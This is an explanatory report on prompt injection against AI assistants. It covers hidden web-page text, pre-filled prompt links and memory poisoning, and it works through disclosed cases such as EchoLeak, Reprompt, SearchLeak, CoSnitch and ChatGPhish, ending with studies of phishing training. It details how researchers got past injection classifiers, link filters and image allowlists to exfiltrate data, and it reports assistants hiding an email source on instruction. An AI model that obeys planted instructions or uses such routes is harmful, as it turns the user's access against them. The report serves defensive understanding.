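# Design fixes versus user education against prompt injection and malicious AI links

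## How a link, a web page or a stored memory can instruct an AI assistant

Prompt injection is an attack in which an AI model treats an attacker's text as an instruction. It matters most for AI assistants such as ChatGPT, which answer a person's questions and increasingly act for that person by opening web pages, reading email and buying things. An attacker can make an assistant act against its user's interests by putting the right words in a web page, in the address of a link, or in the notes the assistant keeps about the user.

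Security specialists disagree about the remedy. Some think these attacks expose product faults that engineers have to fix. Others think users can help by learning which links to distrust and which permissions to refuse. The disagreement continues a long argument, older than AI assistants, about phishing, which means sending deceptive messages to get people to click a link, give up a password or run a file.

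In the autumn of 2026, AI assistants with wide permissions became an ordinary consumer product. Meta released its Muse assistant on 8 September. Osmonbekov's *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (2026) reported that by 21 October more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set one up, and a quarter of them used it daily. Albergotti's *Meta launches Muse AI assistant* (2026) described how Muse can connect to a user's email, calendar or health information and control them. Meta's figure does not show how many of the 10 million have connected their email. Forlini's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026) reported that on 2 December OpenAI extended its competing Dots from a $100-a-month plan to a $20 one. Dots browse, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts a user connects to them.

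### One sequence of text

AI assistants use large language models, which take in text and continue it one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Hugging Face's *Messages and Special Tokens* explains that the separate message bubbles in a chat window exist only in the interface. Before the model reads anything, the application joins all the messages into a single prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the conversation so far, and any web page, email or document the assistant has fetched.

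Developers insert special tokens that mark where the user's turn begins or where a fetched document starts, so that the model can identify the structure of the chat. As Hugging Face's *Chat templates* points out, the result is still just a sequence of tokens. Training teaches the model to give priority to the developer's instructions, then the user's, and to treat a fetched page as information rather than instructions. But this is only a learned tendency, and no separate mechanism stops a sentence in the fetched page from influencing the model the way a sentence from the user would.

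*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) measures how strong the habit is. The researchers wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in different labels and trained simple classifiers to identify the label from a model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifiers could learn only the label's effect on that activity. The researchers then ran the classifiers on a short conversation about gardening, in an open model from OpenAI. With the correct labels, the classifiers identified the model's reasoning as reasoning with an average probability of 85%. Without labels, the figure was 83%. When the researchers relabelled the entire conversation as the user's words, the figure was still 85%, and the probability that the reasoning was user text was only 2%.

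The gardening chat is only one example, but Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in other models. In those models, text labelled as fetched content but written like a user's request, as a prompt injection can be, registered mostly as the user's. The models relied largely on the passage's style, which an attacker controls, rather than on the developer's label.

Databases once had a similar weakness, and the fix shows what an enforced boundary would look like. A careless program builds a database command by inserting a visitor's username into it. If the username contains a command of its own, the database runs that too, and may delete a table of records. This is called SQL injection, after the language in which such commands are written. The fix is to send the command and the username separately, so that the database never runs the username. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Prompt injection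 attacks against GPT-3* (2022), hoped that AI companies might offer the same arrangement, with one slot for instructions and another for data. In April 2023 he added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture of language models, which would process the contents of both slots as a single sequence.

### Direct and indirect injection

Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" in that post, on 12 September 2022. A day earlier, Riley Goodside had published a demonstration with GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. His prompt asked for a translation from English into French, but the sentence to be translated was an order to ignore the directions above and produce a silly phrase instead. GPT-3 produced the silly phrase, and did so again after Goodside added a warning to the prompt that the text might contain tricks and that the model must not listen to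 them.

This is direct prompt injection, in which the attacker types to the model. The developer usually has the most to lose, because their translation service does something other than translate or reveals its hidden instructions.

In indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim rather than the attacker. The attacker has no access to the conversation and instead plants text in content that the assistant will read on the user's behalf. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for*, arguing that the line between data and instructions blurs once a model retrieves outside material, and that processing an untrusted page is close to running an unknown program. David C gives a simple example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A recruiter asks a model to score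 CVs against a job's requirements, and one candidate has hidden a line in their CV that tells the model to approve it for interview. The recruiter supplied the CV as data, but the model may follow the hidden line as an instruction.

### Three routes into one mailbox

Marta, a hypothetical user, runs a small guesthouse. She has connected an assistant to her email, and it can read her messages and send new ones from her account.

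Marta asks an AI assistant with access to her email to summarise a web page about fire-safety rules for guesthouses. The application fetches the page and adds its text to the model's input. Near the bottom of the page, in white letters on a white background, someone has written a paragraph telling AI assistants that, to complete the summary, they must find the latest message from the reader's bank and forward it to a certain address. Marta can't see the paragraph, but the model receives the text without its colours, so the paragraph looks like any other. If the model treats it as part of the task, it searches her mailbox, forwards the message, and then gives Marta a good summary of the fire-safety rules.

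OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that models have grown less vulnerable to blunt commands of this sort, and that attackers have responded by adopting con artists' methods, with passages that resemble routine office correspondence. These passages reach the assistant by the same route. The attacker does not have to wait for Marta to visit a page, because an email to her works just as well if her assistant sorts the inbox by itself. Security specialists call an attack zero-click when the victim does not need to do anything with the attacker's content. Assistants that act unprompted leave more room for such attacks, and OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* advertises that Dots find ways to help before the user asks.

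The second route is a link. Many assistants accept a web address made up of the assistant's own site, a question mark and the text of a prompt. Anyone who follows the link finds the assistant open with that text already loaded, as if they had typed it. These pre-filled prompt links have many legitimate uses, as researchers explained on a Microsoft podcast (2026). A news site, for example, can offer a button that opens the reader's assistant and asks it to summarise the article. According to Microsoft, most major assistants support these links, which makes them a practical way to attack someone with one click. Marta presses a button marked "Summarise with AI" in a trade newsletter. The button loads a prompt with instructions to write a summary and then search her mailbox.

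The paragraph on the fire-safety page was labelled as fetched content, so a model that followed labels perfectly would have ignored it. The text in the link arrives in the place reserved for Marta's own words, so it is wrongly labelled as hers and the same model would carry out the attack. Improving how models read labels can't prevent this. The application has to stop presenting a stranger's words as the user's.

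The third route is the assistant's memory. Assistants keep notes from one conversation to the next, such as a user's dietary needs or preferred style of letter, and the application adds the relevant notes to later prompts. Suppose the hidden paragraph or the pre-filled prompt had instead instructed the assistant to remember that Marta always copies guest lists to a second address, described as her accountant's. Nothing happens until three weeks later, when she asks the assistant to email a guest list to her business partner and it also sends the list to the attacker.

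Microsoft (2026) calls this kind of planting memory poisoning. It is dangerous because a stored entry can affect later conversations unrelated to the one in which it arrived, as Help Net Security's *That “summarize with AI” button might be manipulating you* notes. By then, Marta may have closed the page and forgotten the newsletter. Unless the application has recorded where the entry came from, it looks like something she told the assistant herself.

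### From a wrong answer to a loss

A chatbot with no access to anything can still do damage by following planted text, such as by recommending a fraudulent supplier or summarising a document falsely. Greshake and colleagues warned that people may trust such an answer more than they would a scam email. But Marta's bank message left her mailbox only because the assistant could access the mailbox and send things out of it.

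OpenAI describes the combination with two terms from older software security. An attack needs a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. The fire-safety page, the link and the memory entry are all sources. The sinks are the assistant's tools, the functions it can call to act on the world, especially those that send information out. Much of the data worth stealing comes through connectors, which are permissions that let the assistant read or act in other accounts, such as email or file storage.

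Marta's assistant could still leak her data even without permission to send email. This kind of theft, which security specialists call exfiltration, needs only a channel to the outside, and a web request is one. A web address can carry data after its question mark, just as the pre-filled link carried a prompt. If the planted text gets the assistant to open a page on the attacker's server, with a sign-in code from Marta's mailbox at the end of the address, the server receives the code with the request. To Marta, it would look as though her assistant had looked something up.

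### The confused deputy

In computer security, a program is a confused deputy when someone who lacks its privileges gets it to misuse them. *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy, describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers could use a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, and choose a file for its debugging notes. Tymshare had also given the compiler permission to write to a system directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing records. A customer who had learned the billing file's name gave it to the compiler as the file for the debugging notes. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

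Hardy asked who was to blame, and his answer applies well to AI assistants. The code that wrote the debugging notes was correct until somebody gave the compiler the extra permission. From then on, the compiler acted with authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and had no way to specify which it was using for a given file.

An assistant that summarises web pages is in a similar position. It does little harm until someone connects it to a mailbox, after which anyone who writes a page it reads can try to use the mailbox owner's authority. The comparison is now common. *AI Injection Attacks*, a post on the browser-security blog text/plain, applies it to assistants that mistake web content for their user's instructions. The comparison is limited, though, because Hardy's compiler followed fixed rules and he could set out a design that tied each file name to the authority to write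 there, whereas David C holds that language models are inherently confusable.

### Who gets deceived

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* introduces the attack by comparing it to phishing, with an AI as the target instead of a person. In both attacks, a stranger uses an ordinary channel to send a message to a person or AI with access the stranger lacks. The stranger doesn't need to break in, because the message can trick the recipient into using that access on the stranger's behalf.

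In phishing, however, the person who is harmed is also the person who was deceived, so they had at least a chance to notice. Marta had no such chance with the fire-safety page, because she asked for a summary of a page she had reason to read, and only the model was deceived. The link is closer to phishing, since somebody had to get her to press a button. But the usual advice to check where a link leads would have misled her, because this one led to her assistant's genuine website. With the stored memory, any mistake she made was weeks old by the time it harmed her.

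A phishing email reaches thousands of different people, some wary and some in a hurry, while a hidden paragraph is read by the same few AI models over and over. A paragraph that works on one assistant will therefore probably work on many others like it. This helps attackers at first, but it later helps engineers, who can change one product for all its users at once, which nobody can do with the habits of a population.

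### Two kinds of defence

A user-education defence works only if people recognise an attack and act on it. For Marta, it would mean learning to distrust "Summarise with AI" buttons from unfamiliar senders and to check her assistant's stored memories for entries she never made. A design-level defence is a change to the product that protects people who do not recognise the attack. Her assistant might lose access to the mailbox while it reads a stranger's page, or refuse to save a memory that came from a link.

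Companies use both design fixes and user education. OpenAI lists user education alongside model training, automated monitoring and technical limits on where data can go, and it concedes that its safety tips may not prevent every injection. Some measures have features of both approaches. One of OpenAI's tips is to keep an assistant logged out of accounts that a task does not require. The user has to follow this advice, but once she has, it protects her even if she never notices an attack. A confirmation box that appears before an email is sent is part of the product's design, but it protects the user only if she reads it and notices that something is wrong.

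## Attacks on AI assistants by link, page and memory, 2025 to 2026

Most public knowledge of these attacks comes from security companies. Their researchers find a flaw in a product, report it privately to the maker, and publish an account after the maker has had time to fix it. These accounts are technically detailed, but they also advertise the security companies' own products, so their explanations of how an attack works deserve more trust than their descriptions of how serious it is.

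Five of the best-documented cases concern two Microsoft products called Copilot. Copilot Personal is a consumer chatbot. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that companies buy for their staff, and it can search any email, files, calendars and chats an employee has permission to see.

### EchoLeak and ReLeak

In January 2025 researchers at Aim Labs, now called Cato AI Labs, told Microsoft that they could steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending somebody an email, which the recipient did not have to open. Ravia (2025) explains the attack in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*.

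When an employee asks Copilot a question, Copilot searches the company's documents and her mailbox for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input. Those passages may include text from a stranger's email. To make this more likely, Aim Labs wrote one long email with many sections. Each section had a heading on a common office topic, such as onboarding or leave of absence, and repeated the same instructions. Such search systems usually split long documents into pieces and match each piece separately, so a single email could be retrieved for many different questions.

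Microsoft already had several protections against attacks like this. One was a classifier, a separate model trained to recognise prompt injections before they reached Copilot. Aim Labs got past it by phrasing the instructions as a request to the human recipient and never mentioning AI. Ravia points out that such an email is inherently difficult to detect because it reads like a request from one colleague to another.

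Another protection removed outside links from Copilot's answers, since a link's address can carry stolen data. But the filter recognised only links written in the usual way. Markdown, the formatting language used in Copilot's answers, also lets a writer put the address separately, below the text. The attack still needed the user to click the link, so Aim Labs had Copilot produce an image instead, which browsers load automatically.

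The one remaining obstacle was that Microsoft's page let the browser load images only from approved sites, which did not include the attacker's server. The researchers looked for an approved site that would fetch any address on request. SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service, would do so only if the victim first accepted an invitation, but a preview service in Microsoft Teams did not require that step. The browser requested an image from Teams, Teams requested it from the attacker's server, and the server recorded the address, which contained the stolen data.

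*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that the employee would have seen only what looked like a broken link or image. The email also contained an instruction never to refer to it, for compliance reasons, so Copilot did not cite it as a source. Ravia concludes that, as far as Aim Labs knows, no user behaviour or administrator setting could have prevented the theft. Aim Labs was selling its own protective software, but the mechanism supports the claim, because all the employee did was ask her employer's assistant a question about work.

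Reddy and Gujral date Microsoft's first repairs to April 2025 and the full fix to May, before the public disclosure on 11 June. Microsoft made the change on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Copilot now strips images and the overlooked type of link from outside content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using outside messages in some contexts.

Ravia thinks the underlying fault is broader than any of the loopholes. An email from outside the company led the model to handle the company's internal data, which he calls an "LLM scope violation". This is another case of Hardy's confused deputy, and Ravia expected it in other assistants that retrieve documents the same way.

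On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presented three new zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot from the same research team. As before, an ordinary request to Copilot can trigger the attack even if the user hasn't opened the malicious email. The data can leave through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code that Copilot runs (AIAIAI.FYI, *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot*, 2026). Microsoft's documentation had described the environment for running code as closed to outgoing traffic, but the block failed.

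Microsoft patched the three attacks on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the researchers as saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak.

### Reprompt, SearchLeak and CoSnitch

Researchers at the security company Varonis found three ways to attack Copilot with pre-filled prompt links. In each case the link led to a genuine Microsoft site.

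Varonis' *Reprompt* describes an attack on Copilot Personal. When the user clicked a link, Copilot immediately ran the attacker's text. The text was an instruction to add the user's personal details to an address on the attacker's server and then open that address. The attack didn't require the user to have connected any other accounts, because Copilot already held her past conversations and what it had learned about her.

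Copilot usually refused to open an address without a good reason, so the researchers disguised the request as a puzzle the user needed help with. Copilot also checked addresses for sensitive data and removed it, but only in the first request. Varonis guesses that this limit was meant to save time. So the researchers told Copilot to do everything twice and compare the results. In a test with an invented secret phrase, Copilot removed the phrase from the first request but sent it with the second.

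After each request, the attacker's server replied with the next instruction, so Copilot disclosed the user's location, then what it knew about her, then a summary of her last conversation. The later instructions were not in the link, so even someone who decoded and read the whole address would not have found them. Closing the chat did not stop the attack. Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026) reported that the researchers extracted a target's name, location and details of events from the chat history.

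Varonis reported the flaw behind Reprompt in August 2025, according to The Next Web, and Microsoft patched it in January 2026. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for companies, was not vulnerable.

The company version of Copilot was vulnerable to a similar attack. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (15 June 2026) describes a flaw in the page where employees use Copilot to search company data. The page accepted search terms in its web address, and Copilot treated those terms as instructions. The researchers were surprised that the technique worked, because they had expected this version to have stronger protections.

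Their link had Copilot find an email and put its title into the address of an image. Microsoft's protection against this turned Copilot's answer into plain text so that the browser would not act on any code inside it. But Copilot applied the protection only when the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer as it arrived, and requested the image before the protection took effect.

As with EchoLeak, the browser would load images only from approved sites. One of these was Microsoft's search engine, Bing, whose search-by-image feature fetches a picture from any address it is given. The researchers used this feature to relay the email title to their server. Bing had been on the list of approved sites that Ravia published a year earlier. Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026) describes how one of the ReLeak attacks also used Bing as a relay. Microsoft did not patch any of the ReLeak vulnerabilities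 until September.

An attacker who already has a password may need only an email's subject line to get into the account, because many services put sign-in codes there. Varonis says the same technique could reach the contents of emails, calendar entries and company files. The victim would have seen Copilot working for a moment and then perhaps an odd answer, by which time the data had been stolen.

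Microsoft labelled SearchLeak critical, but The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports lower numerical ratings of 6.5 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-42824* dates the patch to early June, before the disclosure, and says customers did not have to do anything. Varonis does not say which part of the attack Microsoft blocked.

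The third attack took Microsoft longest to patch. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) reports that the researchers notified Microsoft in December 2025 and Microsoft released patches on 18 August 2026. During those eight months, Copilot Personal users were safe from the attack only if nobody else found the flaw. In the same period, Microsoft patched Reprompt and SearchLeak, which exploited the same kind of link.

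CoSnitch combined three flaws. In this account, the first was an undocumented setting in a Copilot link's address that made Copilot run the link's prompt at once. Without the setting, the prompt only filled the input box, and a careful user could read it and choose not to press Enter. The researchers learned of the setting by repeatedly asking Copilot why a prompt could not run automatically. Its answers gradually revealed how the page worked, including the setting and the measures that were supposed to have disabled it.

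The second flaw let the prompt use the victim's connectors and send out what it found. Varonis tested this with a connected Gmail account, and Copilot retrieved an email containing a password. The prompt sent data out by making Copilot put it in a web address and summarise the page at that address. Summarising web pages is an ordinary Copilot feature, so a company monitoring its network would have seen nothing unusual.

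The third flaw was memory poisoning. The researchers hid instructions in a web page and had a user ask Copilot to summarise it. Copilot returned a normal summary but also saved the attacker's text to its memory. In one demonstration, the planted text led Copilot to play down a known software vulnerability. Varonis presents CoSnitch as a one-click attack, which is accurate for the email theft, but the memory demonstration needed only a request to summarise the malicious page, with no pre-filled link.

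A company that suspects a break-in will usually change passwords, end open sessions and perhaps re-register devices, but none of these steps removes a planted memory. The victim has to find and delete the entry in Copilot's settings, and has little reason to look there after receiving an ordinary summary.

### "Summarize with AI" buttons

Businesses were already using pre-filled prompt links to influence assistants' memories. In February 2026 Microsoft published a study of links to AI assistants found in 60 days of email traffic. Its researchers identified 50 distinct prompts designed to plant something in an assistant's memory. The prompts came from 31 companies across more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services. One of the companies was a security vendor. Microsoft found that all 31 were real businesses rather than hackers or scammers.

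A typical prompt was embedded in a button marked "Summarize with AI" on a company's website. It asked the assistant to summarise the page and also to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future conversations. More aggressive prompts added whole passages of marketing copy.

Website owners needed little skill to do this. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools, including ready-made code for the buttons. The makers advertised these tools as a way to build a "presence in AI memory". Some of the businesses may have seen it as ordinary marketing. Microsoft compares it to manipulating search rankings and to adware, software that shows people unwanted advertisements.

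Users had more chance to notice these prompts than to notice any of the Copilot attacks. Hovering over the button would show the full address, including the prompt. After the click, the prompt appeared in the assistant's input field, and any saved memory appeared in the settings. But users who looked would have seen only a polite request to summarise an article and remember where it came from. They would need some knowledge of how assistants use their memories to recognise that as an attack.

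The study counts attempts but doesn't report how many people clicked or how many memories changed. Microsoft says the prompts' effects varied between assistants and over time, and that several behaviours people had reported in Copilot no longer occurred when its researchers tested them. It credits continuing measures, such as filters for known injection patterns and better separation of user instructions from outside content, rather than a patch on a particular date.

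The consequences are also uncertain. In two hypothetical examples from Microsoft, a finance chief signs a large contract with a supplier because of a memory planted weeks earlier, and a small business owner puts the company's reserves into cryptocurrency on a poisoned recommendation. The examples show why a planted preference could matter, especially since some of the real prompts promoted sources of medical and financial advice.

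### ChatGPhish

The security company Permiso published *ChatGPhish* on 29 May 2026. The paper describes an attack on ChatGPT's summaries of web pages, in which the attacker deceives the assistant in order to deceive the person using it.

The researchers added text to a page saying that any summary must follow a two-part format, with a normal summary and a notice about the user's account. They opened the page in Firefox and used the browser's menu to ask ChatGPT for a summary. ChatGPT summarised the page properly but added a warning that someone had connected a new device to the account, with a link to click. The link led to a site the researchers had chosen, and nothing in the answer showed that the link came from the page. The attack worked on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and on an ordinary web page the researchers had built.

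ChatGPT also loaded images automatically, so an attacker's server could learn the user's IP address, browser type and the time ChatGPT produced the answer. The image could also be a QR code. Someone who scanned it would open the attacker's site on a phone, without first seeing the site's address and without any protections installed on the computer.

This attack does not steal files or email. Apart from the tracking image, it works only if the user clicks the link or scans the code, and what follows is ordinary phishing. A cautious user therefore has a chance to stop it, which nobody had with EchoLeak. But much of the usual advice is about unexpected messages from strangers, and this warning appears in ChatGPT's own window, in an answer the user requested. Users who have learned to distrust account warnings in emails may not think to distrust one there.

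Microsoft issued patches, but OpenAI's response was much less clear. Permiso reported the problem on 29 April, and OpenAI replied the next day that it could not reproduce the attack from the details provided. Permiso sent a fuller report on 1 May. OpenAI first classified it as not applicable, which suggests some doubt over whether the problem was a security flaw. It later classified the report as a duplicate of an earlier one, which implies that it already knew about the problem. Permiso's account, published four weeks later, mentions no fix. CloudEagle's *ChatGPhish* (2026) says that the technology news site The Register reproduced the attack on the day Permiso published its account.

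### How much of this is real abuse

Researchers found similar weaknesses in other companies' assistants during 2026. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reported that four teams had broken AI agents within ten days in July. Their methods included poisoned memory, and their targets included Anthropic's Claude for Chrome. Later that month, *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described how one phishing link could have led a ChatGPT product to create malicious agents. *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that a one-click flaw in Rovo, an assistant from the software company Atlassian, had been fixed. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* described a zero-click flaw in the same assistant.

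These were demonstrations, as were the Copilot attacks. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, meaning that it worked on a product in real use. They report no evidence that anyone used it against a victim, and neither does Varonis for CoSnitch or Cato for ReLeak. WinBuzzer's *Microsoft Patches Copilot SearchLeak Data-Theft Flaw* (2026) reports that there was no public evidence of active exploitation when Varonis disclosed SearchLeak.

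Some of these reassurances are stronger than others. Varonis itself said that CoSnitch's outgoing requests looked like normal Copilot activity and that a planted memory left no log entry that security software would flag, so an outside company could easily miss such an attack. Microsoft is better placed to know, because it runs Copilot on its servers and can search its records once it understands a technique. According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that EchoLeak had affected no customers. That is better evidence than a researcher's failure to find victims, although Microsoft had an obvious interest in the answer.

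Microsoft found the "Summarize with AI" buttons on live websites and in real email. They are the clearest evidence here of people outside security research planting instructions for assistants, and their purpose was promotion rather than theft. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were also developing tools to use indirect prompt injection against AI agents.

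The known abuse is therefore much milder than what researchers have shown to be possible. This may be because criminals still have easier ways to steal email, such as ordinary phishing, or because some thefts have gone unnoticed. The public evidence is insufficient to determine how much each factor contributes.

The table sets out the main cases. Dates in the last column refer to the vendor's patches, not to publication.

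| Case | What the user did | What the user could have seen | Design choice that made it possible | What the vendor changed, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Asked Copilot a work question | At most, a broken link or image | Copilot mixed outside email with internal data, and the page loaded images automatically | Microsoft completed a server-side fix in May 2025; Copilot now strips certain links and images from outside content |
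| Reprompt, Copilot Personal | Clicked a link to Copilot | A genuine Microsoft address with a long prompt in it, but not the later instructions | Copilot ran text from the link, and checked only the first outgoing request | Microsoft patched it in January 2026 |
| SearchLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Clicked a link to Copilot's search page | Copilot working briefly, then perhaps an odd answer | Copilot followed search terms as instructions, and the page displayed answers before making them safe | Microsoft patched it on its servers in early June 2026 |
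| CoSnitch, Copilot Personal | Clicked a link, or asked for a summary of a web page | For the link, a prompt running by itself; for the page, a normal summary and a new entry in the memory settings | An undocumented setting ran prompts automatically, and text from a web page could write to memory | Microsoft patched it on 18 August 2026 |
| "Summarize with AI" buttons, several assistants | Pressed a button on a website or in an email | The full prompt in the address and the input field, and any saved memory in the settings | Assistants accepted prompts from links and let them write to memory | Microsoft describes continuing protections in Copilot, with no single patch date |
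| ChatGPhish, ChatGPT | Asked for a summary of a web page, then clicked a link or scanned a code | A false account warning inside ChatGPT's answer | ChatGPT displayed links and images from the page without marking their origin | Permiso records no fix as of 29 May 2026 |
| ReLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Made an ordinary request to Copilot | An unread email in the inbox | Copilot retrieved outside email and still had three ways to send data out | Microsoft patched the three attacks on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November 2026 |

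## The case for educating users, and what trials of phishing training found

Telling users to be careful costs a company almost nothing, and it can do so on the day a new kind of attack appears, while repairs take longer. Microsoft took about eight months to patch CoSnitch, and during that time a Copilot user who never followed links into an AI assistant was safe from the one-click version of the attack.

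That is the simplest argument for educating users, but education could have protected them during those eight months only if they had already learned to distrust links that open an assistant. Varonis did not publish its findings until the day Microsoft released the patches, so nobody could warn users about this attack while it was most dangerous.

A second argument for education is that some attacks depend on deceiving the user. One of the three ways Microsoft lists to poison an assistant's memory is to persuade users to paste in a prompt that somebody else has written. The assistant then receives text that its own user meant to send. Software can look for suspicious phrases, but the user decides whether to trust a stranger's "useful prompt". ChatGPhish also depended on the user believing a false account warning and following its link.

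Education can also protect employees who learn nothing from it. If one employee recognises an attack and reports it, the security team can remove the same email from everyone else's inbox. So a company may need only a few alert employees, as long as they report attacks quickly.

### What the advice asks people to notice

Microsoft and Varonis both published advice for users alongside their research. Much of this advice adapts familiar phishing guidance, and it works less well when the link leads to a genuine assistant.

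Microsoft's first recommendation is to hover over a link to see where it leads, especially if it points to an AI assistant. A pre-filled prompt link leads to the assistant's real site, so the warning sign is the text after the question mark in the address, where codes often replace spaces and punctuation. A patient reader could still find the word "remember" in the address behind a "Summarize with AI" button. But phone users can't hover with a pointer, and in the Reprompt attack the later instructions were not in the address.

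Microsoft also tells people to treat links to assistants as cautiously as downloads that can run programs. The comparison is fair for a link that can trigger a mailbox search. But many publishers use the same kind of link for harmless summaries, so anyone who followed the advice strictly would have to give up a convenient feature.

Varonis advises users to read a pre-filled prompt before it runs, which works when the link only fills the input box. Microsoft suggests watching for phrases such as "always" and "from now on". Neither tip would have helped against CoSnitch, which ran its prompt as the page loaded. Varonis also tells users to close the session if Copilot does something unexpected, but it reports that the CoSnitch prompt finished running even if the user closed the tab immediately.

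Checking stored memories is more promising because users can do it in their own time, but they first have to find the list. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, Saved memories is under Settings > Chat > Copilot chat > Manage settings > Personalization. Microsoft acknowledges in the same post that users who suspected a problem "wouldn't know how to check or fix it".

Marta, the guesthouse owner, also has to recognise the bad entry. She would probably notice a note about copying guest lists to an accountant, since she never gave that instruction. A note that she trusts a certain trade magazine is harder to judge, because assistants routinely save such preferences. Clearing the memory from time to time, as Microsoft suggests, avoids this problem but also deletes the useful entries.

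Microsoft also suggests asking the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation and give references. The answer might expose a planted preference, but it comes from the same assistant that the attacker has influenced. The EchoLeak email showed that an attacker can instruct an assistant not to mention its source.

The advice to be selective about what an assistant reads is even harder to follow. Microsoft warns that even trusted websites can contain injections in their comments, forums and reviews, so choosing reputable sites is not enough. In the zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the user did not choose the malicious email.

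Varonis's advice to connect only the services users actively use is the strongest, because it limits what an attacker can take without requiring them to notice anything. But it can't protect the accounts they do use, which for most people include email.

### Studies that favour training

Researchers have been teaching people to recognise phishing for about twenty years, and that work provides the best evidence on whether advice like this changes what people do.

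Most of the early results were encouraging. In *Sixteen Years of Phishing User Studies*, Baki and Verma (2021) pooled ten studies and found that training made people better at telling phishing from legitimate emails and websites. The average improvement was 0.68 standard deviations for emails and 1.68 for websites. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average trained person did better than about 75% of the comparison group on emails and about 95% on websites.

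Those are large effects, but the studies used different comparison groups and tests. Some comparison groups had no training, while others had an older kind. Some researchers sent people simulated attacks in their daily lives, while others showed them a set of messages and asked which were fraudulent. People who are asked that question already know to look for fraud. The benefits also did not always last. In one study that Baki and Verma reviewed, schoolchildren improved after a lesson but had lost the improvement four weeks later.

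*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) offers more recent support. It followed more than 1,300 employees of 20 companies in one European group for 12 months, during which they received over 13,000 simulated phishing emails. Anyone who clicked a link, downloaded a file or entered personal information had to complete a short lesson before going back to work. In January, before the lessons began, 8.5% of the emails succeeded. In the last three months of the year, the success rate averaged 4.2%.

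This study had no untrained control group, so it can't show how much of the fall was due to the lessons. The researchers used 31 email templates whose success rates ranged from zero to 36%, so a few months of less convincing emails could produce a fall even if nobody had learned anything. The lowest monthly figure, 2.8%, came in August, when many employees were on holiday.

Tóth and colleagues also found that new employees made up less than 10% of the workforce during hiring periods but accounted for about 25% of the successful attacks. The regular exercises may have made longer-serving employees more careful. But the new employees had recently passed a compulsory security course, which had not protected them very well. They were also still learning what a normal email from their employer looked like.

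### A trial at a hospital

A randomised control group deals with the problem of changing emails, because trained and untrained people receive the same ones. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, reported such a trial with more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large healthcare organisation. Each employee received one simulated phishing email a month for eight months, from a set of ten.

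The hospital randomly divided its staff into five groups. If people in the control group clicked on the link, they saw an ordinary error message. In the other groups, they saw one of four kinds of training:

- a page of general tips
- a general exercise with questions and answers
- a page of tips about the email they had just clicked on
- an exercise about that email

This is embedded phishing training, which gives the lesson at the moment of the mistake.

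The training helped only slightly. Across the ten emails, the trained groups' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower on average than the control group's. The choice of email made a far bigger difference. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about resetting an Outlook account, while 30.8% clicked on one about a change to the vacation policy. The click rate for the vacation email was 31% in the control group and between 30% and 32% in each trained group.

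Many employees who avoided one email clicked on a later one. About 10% clicked in the first month, but by the end of the eighth month 56% had clicked at least once.

Ho and colleagues also looked at the annual security course required of all employees. People who had completed it within the past month clicked about as often as people who had not taken it for over a year. This comparison had no untrained group, but if the course worked and its effects faded, recent trainees should have clicked less often.

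The results were weak partly because people hardly looked at the embedded training. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Volunteers in one earlier laboratory study spent 15 minutes on their training. Ho and colleagues think this difference helps explain why laboratory studies found larger benefits. People were as likely to complete a later session as their first, so boredom with repeated lessons does not seem to explain the low engagement.

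The one better result came from interactive exercises. People who completed one had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than people who were given one but did not finish it. This may mean that good training works when people pay attention. But the hospital could not randomly assign who finished, and those who did may have been more careful to begin with.

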